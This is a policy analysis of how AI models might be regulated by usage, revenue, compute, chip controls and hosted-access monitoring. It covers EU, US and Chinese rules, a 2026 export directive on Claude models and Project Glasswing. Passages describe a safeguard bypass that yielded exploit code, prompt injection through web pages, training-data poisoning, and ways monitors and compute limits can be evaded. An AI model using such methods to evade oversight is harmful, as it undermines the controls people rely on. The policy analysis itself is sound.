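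A provider knows its business customers from its contracts and from the API keys they use to send requests to the model. But a customer may be a freelancer or an app with 5 million users, so Röttger and colleagues would make the app's owner report its users too. The authority would add up the monthly reports from every company offering the same model, including all the hosts of an open-weight model. The number of business customers is a useful guide to how many products would fail together if the model had a fault, but a provider could still lower its own count by selling through one large reseller.

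Public data cannot replace these reports. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts, social media mentions and search volumes, because none of these shows how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

### Counting money

Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities. A company could try to stay below a limit by moving its AI business into a separate firm, unless the rule counts affiliated firms together. A revenue test mainly identifies companies that can afford to comply, and it is a poor measure of use. A free service with millions of users may earn almost nothing, while a large retailer that earns billions may run a chatbot that few people use.

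Research spending also appears in a company's accounts, although officials would have to define which projects count. Companies could evade a spending limit by classifying research as something else or splitting it among several firms. Spending complements a count of users because it tracks dangers that arise during development, including dangers from models that no customer has used.

### Counting computation

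Providers and cloud companies can measure total inference in tokens or chip-hours. A customer can hide some of its inference from them by splitting the work among providers, or all of it by using private hardware. Total inference tracks harms that need many copies of a model, such as mass fraud or the replacement of a government's analysts. But the total alone does not distinguish these uses from harmless ones, such as millions of people asking for recipes.

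A provider can also record how much inference each request uses, which is a better guide to what the model can do on a hard task. Users could evade a per-request limit by breaking the task into several requests and combining the results. The provider could detect this only by examining what the requests were for. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does.

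Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, but none is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself.

### What existing laws count

The EU's AI Act considers both compute and reach. Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk:

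- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the training compute, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market
- the number of registered end-users

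The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It gives no figure for end-users. Reaching that threshold does not automatically give a model systemic-risk status, because the presumption concerns only one criterion. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria.

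The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), updated to 30 July, shows no change to Annex XIII.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services, lets the Commission designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The provider must then assess the service's risks to society every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. A chatbot falls under this rule only if it qualifies as a platform or search engine. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of these services or are such services themselves, with some exceptions.

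Under California's SB 53, a company's obligations depend partly on its revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Because the revenue test applies only to companies that meet the compute threshold, the law does not cover a company whose models all fall below that threshold, however many people use them.

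The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a different test, based on whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the American advocacy group ARI counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further, and wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities.

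China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, set no minimum number of users. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules exempt companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public in China. Pistillo and Villalobos note that an AI law drafted by Chinese scholars in 2024 would have singled out large models by compute, parameters or scale of use.

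### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the rules on the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Like rules based on use, this proposal responds to training compute becoming a worse guide to risk, though it does not measure use either.

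Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Officials would have to decide whether to include failed runs and the generation of synthetic data. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its inference might count as training. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any particular model. A developer may protect a valuable training method poorly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators often supervise as whole companies because their products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drugmaker's actions after shipping a medicine rarely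 make it more dangerous.

Under this approach, a company could report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it trains, stores or runs, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The duties could range from such reports to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several firms that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for large American companies but less so for a foreign developer whose accounts American officials cannot inspect. The rule also would not cover anyone who reached the frontier for less than $1 billion a year.

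Lawfare describes another form of company-based regulation, which the US executive branch is considering. All frontier developers would be subject to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules have the force of law. A company could appeal against the organisation's decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control the organisation, or that its rules would be stifling.

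### Adding inference to a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the training-compute threshold but adjust it for inference. They mean the inference spent on one request, not the model's total use. If a developer spends more than the optimal amount for a model of that size, officials would work out how much additional training would have given the same improvement:

- adjusted compute = training compute × the increase in training that would give the same improvement

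In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and uses 10^15 FLOP for inference, when the optimal amount is 10^11. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model would therefore count as a 10^26 FLOP model and cross the EU's threshold. The error does not affect the result, because they expect gains on general tasks to level off after two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute.

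The starting figure is a bigger problem. A model of the best size for 10^24 FLOP of training compute has about 90 billion parameters, so it uses about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would use over 1,000 times the supposed optimum. Applied literally, the rule would put almost every model of this size over the EU's threshold, so a workable version would have to define a normal number of tokens for each kind of task.

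Enforcement would also be difficult. Extra inference can replace more training in mathematics and coding than in other fields, so officials might have to monitor hundreds of models trained with only about 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the cost of heavy inference may deter many developers from using it.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose combining the two kinds of compute in one score:

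- score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With base-10 logarithms, a tenfold increase in training compute adds a to the score, and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds b. Ord's rule of thumb for effective training has the same form, with b equal to 0.7 times a. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call their score an imperfect approximation of capability. They do not set the weights or a cut-off, and they do not specify whether inference compute is measured per task or in total.

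### Two models under different rules

Suppose company A has trained a model using slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. The model has 400 billion active parameters and generates 1 billion tokens a day for 300 business customers. The company earns $200 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on research.

Company B used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 32 billion active parameters, but the model generates 1 trillion tokens a day. It has 20,000 business customers in the EU and powers a public chatbot in Europe and China, with 50 million monthly users in the EU. Company B earns $1 billion a year and spends $300 million on research.

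By the rule of thumb for inference, model A uses 8 × 10^20 FLOP a day and model B uses 6.4 × 10^22. Model B's total inference compute matches its training compute after 78 days. If a rule added all inference to training compute, model B would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold on about the same day.

| Rule | Model or company A | Model or company B |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold (10^25 FLOP) | Covered | Not covered |
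| EU designation under Annex XIII | Already covered | Possible, with a presumed high market impact |
| Digital Services Act (45 million users) | Not covered | Covered if the chatbot counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it |
| SB 53, basic duties | Covered | Not covered, too little compute |
| SB 53, duties of large developers | Not covered, too little revenue | Not covered, too little compute |
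| China's filing duty | Not covered | Covered if the chatbot could influence public opinion |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion of research spending | Covered | Not covered |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's adjusted compute, at 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered if requests use two to three times the normal inference |
| Training plus all inference, at 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered after 78 days |

The combined score depends on choices that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues leave open. If the score uses total daily inference and gives training and inference a weight of 1 each, model A scores 26.0 + 20.9 = 46.9 and model B scores 24.7 + 22.8 = 47.5. If inference gets half the weight of training, model A has the higher score, 36.5 to 36.1.

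If the score uses inference per task, and both models spend 10,000 tokens on each task, model A scores higher however the score's components are weighted. Model B's popularity has no effect on the result. An authority would learn more from two separate figures, since model A is a concern because of what it can do and model B because of how many people rely on it.

### Private copies and small groups

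If company B published its model's weights, many people could run private copies, and no provider could count them. Röttger and colleagues would count employees who use a copy on their company's servers, provided the company has enough users to report. They exclude individuals who run a model only for themselves, because requiring them to report would be impractical and would hardly change a total in the millions. This makes sense for measuring a model's influence on society, but it misses the people with the most reason to avoid a provider's monitoring.

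Serious misuse also needs very little inference compared with a popular service. GPT-6 Astra's median attack in AISI's test used at most 8.6 million tokens, which model B generates in less than a second. A criminal group making 10,000 such attacks in a month would need about 2.9 billion tokens a day, or 0.3% of model B's output. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees use about 30 times as many tokens as that group would. A trigger low enough to cover the criminals would also cover many ordinary companies, and the criminals would not report their use anyway.

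A usage trigger also comes too late to control publication. A new open-weight model has no users on the day its developer publishes it. By the time enough people use it to trigger the rule, anyone who wanted the weights for a harmful purpose could already have them.

Supporters can reply that these triggers are meant for accidents and social effects at scale. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but think it is almost certainly already causing harms, including political bias, stereotypes and misinformation. A widely used model can spread these even if it is far from the frontier and nobody intends harm.

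Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn of faults in a system that much of the economy depends on. An attacker could hide instructions on a web page that trick AI agents into revealing private data, or plant material in the training data that makes a model malfunction later. Either attack could disrupt many companies at once, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities.

If a fault causes harm in one of every million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would cause harm about 100 times a day, while a private copy with 1,000 a day would do so about once every three years. Correcting the fault in the large service would also help most, because its provider can change the model for every user at once.

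The reply justifies usage triggers for these harms, provided the duties suit them. Testing a popular model for bias would help make its answers fairer, but protecting its weights from theft would not. Röttger and colleagues found that the four main risks in a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice all came from frontier capabilities. Most of the draft's duties were general enough to cover bias too, but a provider regulated because its model was widely used would also have had some duties that did little about the relevant risks.

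None of this helps with small groups that misuse private copies. A usage trigger would also miss a developer that kept its strongest model for internal work, such as automating AI research, although a rule based on research spending could cover that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident in supporting a very large investment in protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

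## Controls on chips, cloud providers and hosted access

Rules based on how widely a model is used miss people who run private copies. Those people still need chips, which many rent from cloud companies. Other people use a model on its provider's servers and never hold the weights. A government could regulate inference through cloud companies, model providers or the chips themselves. The possible controls range from better record-keeping, which customers would hardly notice, to a treaty that would put most of the world's AI chips under inspection.

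### What cloud companies can record

Cloud companies already collect much of the data an authority would want. According to Ansari's April 2026 study of hardware controls, they record the type of chip, the hours used, the links between chips, the power draw and the network traffic for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. These records don't cover private clusters. The study cites Lennart Heim and colleagues, who call this kind of monitoring "highly feasible" and want cloud companies to keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce the rules.

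President Biden's revoked executive order also required reports on any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

A licence that applies to training but not to inference requires someone to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the customer's data. Training usually keeps every chip busy for weeks, with a burst of traffic between chips after each step, while commercial inference rises and falls with demand. Software has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but it was distinguishing training from computing work in general, which is probably easier than distinguishing it from inference on a similar model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is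 inference, so even perfect software would label it as inference even though it is part of training.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. A company would verify a large customer's identity, owners, key staff and purpose, add up the customer's chip-hours, and issue warnings at set fractions of the regulatory threshold. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit speed would take about 7 million hours to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million hours. A customer who used 3.4 million hours at each of three companies would pass the threshold without setting off the warning at any of them.

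Ansari rates these checks as feasible in the near term. A single company can carry them out easily, but combining counts across companies is harder. The checks also suit training better than inference, because a training customer commits to one large job while inference customers send enormous numbers of small requests, often generated by programs.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

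*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, largely closes that route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The bureau decides applications case by case, and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

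The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts serving such a company later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS did not have to declare that renting computing power is an export.

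"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For an H100:

- performance of one chip: 990 × 16, or about 15,800 units
- chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760

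At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, and under six weeks to reach the 10^24 limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. The BIS threshold that allows 760 H100s allows at most about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which fill roughly four racks. Four of the older GB200 racks could generate about 140 billion tokens a day with a model like Kimi K2.6, based on Epoch AI's estimate. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than inference, although BIS says it is concerned about both.

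A company could try to split a training run across several sites, renting 700 H100s at each. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centers, which share resources and work as one. Sites training one model together would probably count as linked, but the owner of each site might not know about the others.

The rule depends on where a customer is based, so it misses American and European customers, as well as Chinese companies using their own chips at home. It also leaves other firms free to serve Chinese models. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, count at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. An authority that wanted to limit dangerous open-weight models could ask those companies to check their customers or refuse certain uses, but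 someone who downloads the weights to a private machine bypasses them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

### What a model's provider can already do

Providers have far more control over hosted access, because every request passes through their servers. In September 2026, Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing inference. Six monitor inference, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven limit what users can do.

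| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology in use | 15 | Counting tokens, tracing requests to accounts, filtering answers, limiting request rates, suspending a deployment |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Logging which experts a model uses, proving that it ran in a protected part of the chip |
| Five to ten years of research | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, hardware certificates for each answer |
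| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

A mechanism belongs in the first row if at least one major provider sells a product with the necessary technology, even if an adversary could defeat it. Ansari separately assesses how well each mechanism holds up against three levels of skill and four kinds of adversary: the developer, the company running the model, the user, and anyone who modifies the model or builds software around it. For the fifteen mechanisms in commercial use, Ansari rates the protection as adequate in 36 of the 119 relevant combinations of mechanism and adversary.

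None of these controls is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state also operates the meters and keeps the logs. Protected hardware could make its reports more trustworthy, but providers do not yet offer such hardware in the services customers use to access the leading models.

How long providers normally keep logs also limits what investigators could find. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google keeps some logs for 90 days. If investigators learned of an attack six months later, the relevant logs would probably be gone.

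Ansari alone assigned all twenty readiness ratings. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be precise. The evidence comes mostly from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a briefer look at Amazon's, and documentation shows that a feature exists but not how well it works. The ratings apply only to commercial providers, and Ansari treats private hardware and independently run open-weight models as gaps in coverage.

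### The June 2026 directive on Claude

In June, a government order tested one of these mechanisms, account identification. Ansari counts it among the fifteen in commercial use, but it shows only which account sent a request, and the government wanted Anthropic to know each user's nationality.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two are versions of one model, released three days earlier. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for a small number of organisations that used it to secure software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling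 both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have downloaded Kimi K2.7, but it took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people.

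### Whether access is an export

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's answers as a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release. The directive had a stronger legal basis for covering foreign employees who handled the weights directly.

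The government could reply that a user who sends enough questions can distil the model, so access amounts to a slow release. The essay counters that the regulations exclude finished programs of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though an expert can, with difficulty, work backwards from one to something like its source code.

Another theory is that a model's answers can be controlled technology. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised this possibility, and an article in Just Security gives the example of a foreign user who gets a model to write code for a missile's guidance system. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the Commerce Department's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no controlled answers. It also restricted foreigners from every country, although a regulation it cited concerns military intelligence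 in only a few, including Russia and China.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access, sued on 23 June to have a federal court cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the licence requirement a week later. The November rule on remote access did not resolve the dispute, because it concerns access to chips. The rule also formally abolished the export category for weights, which would have been the most direct basis for controlling a model.

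### How the directive ended

On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to quickly share information about misuse, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

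The episode shows that a government can cut off everyone's hosted access to a model within hours, which no licence for training, chips or publication could do. It also shows that a hurried order can be badly targeted. Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter". Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

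A better process would still leave private copies uncontrolled. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI and that the United States should focus on regulating AI at home.

### Controls built into chips

Private copies and hosted models both run on chips, so a control inside the chip could apply to both. The simplest would verify the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

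Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. These checks would help find smuggled chips, but they would not detect misuse in a permitted country because they would not show what a chip was doing.

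A meter inside the chip would count the operations it performs. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small blocks spread across the chip, each able to stop it. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. They are hard to disable all at once, but none has a protective casing.
- A separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.
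- The performance counters already in H100s. This is the cheapest design and the easiest to defeat, because engineers made the counters for finding faults and software can reach them.

The first design also works as a licence. The authority gives the chip a usage allowance, which each computation reduces. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops unless the owner gets a new signed permit. This is the only control in the section that could restrain an uncooperative owner without a site visit.

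A count of operations does not distinguish training from inference, however. Serving a popular model to customers can take as much computation within a few months as training it did. An allowance large enough for that service would also permit another training run, while a smaller one would restrict inference. An authority that wanted to license only training would therefore need a chip that could recognise the type of work as well as measure it.

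The bigger obstacle is time. Ansari found no working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by another 4 years before enough chips have the feature. That puts widespread use between 2032 and 2034. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would by then take:

- after 5.5 years: 10^26 ÷ 3^5.5, or about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP
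- after 8 years: 10^26 ÷ 3^8, or about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Both figures are below the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty. Meters could still detect the largest training runs of the 2030s, but not new runs the size of today's largest.

Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. Ansari suggests the standard that nuclear inspectors use for seals, which only have to show that someone has broken them. That would work for a government that admits inspectors, but not for a criminal group, because nobody would examine its chips.

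### Gathering chips into monitored sites

MIRI's proposed treaty would also cover chips used for inference, since any group of chips above its 16-H100 limit would have to stay in a monitored facility. That limit is far below the cutoffs in American rules. The training times assume that the chips run at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

| Rule | Cutoff, in H100s | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP at the cutoff |
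|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule for clusters (revoked) | 100,000 | 3 days |
| BIS rule on remote access | 760 | 13 months |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 16 | 50 years |

Consolidation would close the largest gap in the lighter regime, which is that evaders could secretly train models at large inference sites. They would be left with only networks of small sites. Inspectors could also notice an operation running enough agents to fill several racks, such as a large hacking campaign.

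A limit set at sixteen H100s would do little to stop people from running single copies of a model. Sixteen H100s have about as much arithmetic speed as 500 Mac Studios, and four Mac Studios can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory. A limit low enough to prevent that would have to cover ordinary desktop computers.

Many lawful owners would exceed the limit. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips would have to go into a monitored site, even though a hospital or law firm might have bought it to keep its records away from outsiders. Inspectors would need to learn enough about how the server is used to rule out training, although proof from protected hardware, once available, could make inspections less intrusive. The limit would also affect more owners over time. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, equipment at the limit that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about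 $125,000 in 2029.

Governments could enforce the rule most easily at large data centers, because these use a lot of electricity, give off heat that shows up in infrared images, and can be monitored by inspectors on site. Small clusters would be harder to detect, since sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a fast home charger for an electric car. Governments also cannot use power consumption to distinguish AI from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

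### Recovering chips already sold

To trace small groups of chips, an authority would have to start from sales records, which identify the first buyer but not necessarily the current owner. Such records have already proved unreliable under export controls. In November, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable. A government that cannot be sure where its exported chips went would find it hard to recover them.

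Even if governments recovered almost all the chips, the rest could still be dangerous. Suppose owners hold chips equal to 10 million H100s and governments find 99% of them. The other 1% equals 100,000 H100s, more than the 75,000 in the largest scattered network that Rahman simulated. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, most of whom would have neither the wish nor the means to combine them, but a state that had deliberately hidden its chips would want to combine them and be able to.

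The prospects are better for unsold chips. If the world's computing capacity in FLOP keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, chips sold from now on will provide about 60% of capacity in one year and 85% in two. Registering new sales could therefore cover most of the world's capacity fairly soon, even if older chips stayed where they were. Suppliers also have some influence over existing owners. Under the November rule, for example, a data center that ignores the conditions risks losing access to newer chips.

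Older chips would make up a smaller share of the total each year, but waiting for them to wear out would not be enough, because better algorithms would let their owners train more capable models on them. The treaty's restrictions on algorithm research would slow this, but would mean supervising what researchers study and publish as well as what companies do with their machines.

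## Defences that work after a capability has spread

Controls on chips and cloud companies miss some private copies of models, and training a model with any given capability costs less every year. A training licence can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but probably can't prevent it. Some researchers conclude that governments should use the delay to prepare. Others want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely, as governments try to do with nuclear material.

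### Non-proliferation and adaptation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for non-proliferation. It compares advanced chips to fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and proposes three measures against terrorists. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their weights from theft, and AI companies would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

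Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at CSET, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this approach has the wrong goal. A government can try to control whichever systems are most advanced at the time, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Controlling the most advanced systems is feasible because they always need the largest computing clusters. A fixed capability needs less compute over time, until it runs on ordinary hardware. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective, starting with enrichment plants and eventually covering anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

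Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and forecasters can add to it by predicting dangerous capabilities. If open-weight models were seven months behind the frontier and forecasters gave five months' warning, defenders would have a year to prepare.

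*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. People can make a harmful use less likely, block it when someone tries it, or repair the damage afterwards. Against hacking, for example, police can pursue the attackers, companies can fix their software, and hospitals can keep backups. The paper describes a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. It defines resilience as a society's capacity to do this, so a country that knows what to do but takes five years to do it is not very resilient.

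In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. They defend it further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. To keep non-proliferation working, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps hosted access too.

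The main precedent for these defences is the automated search for software flaws. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited most because they have better access to the systems they test. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer only finds the flaw and a person must carry out the rest of the attack, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network unaided.

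Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience requires many public bodies to work together and that the American government is bad at this. They object that restrictions provide only a few months' delay, but some of the defences they want need new laws and budgets, which usually take much longer.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both support screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner favours short delays before the release of new capabilities, and thinks export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Toner also finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about whether a government should tighten its controls or rely on defences once a capability becomes cheap.

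### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer for software security in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under the name Project Glasswing. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

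Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Real flaws, according to those firms | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers, including unreviewed ones | 5,087 |
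| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 629 |

The number of fixes is in dispute. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. Anthropic's figure of 629 fixes gives 12%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is therefore probably the better measure, but it still leaves seven out of eight reported flaws without a fix.

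VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and early November, Anthropic's list gained almost 12,000 candidate vulnerabilities but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells such data, so it has an interest in the subject, but some maintainers have similar complaints. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six as minor and were still assessing nine. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders need to judge its claims.

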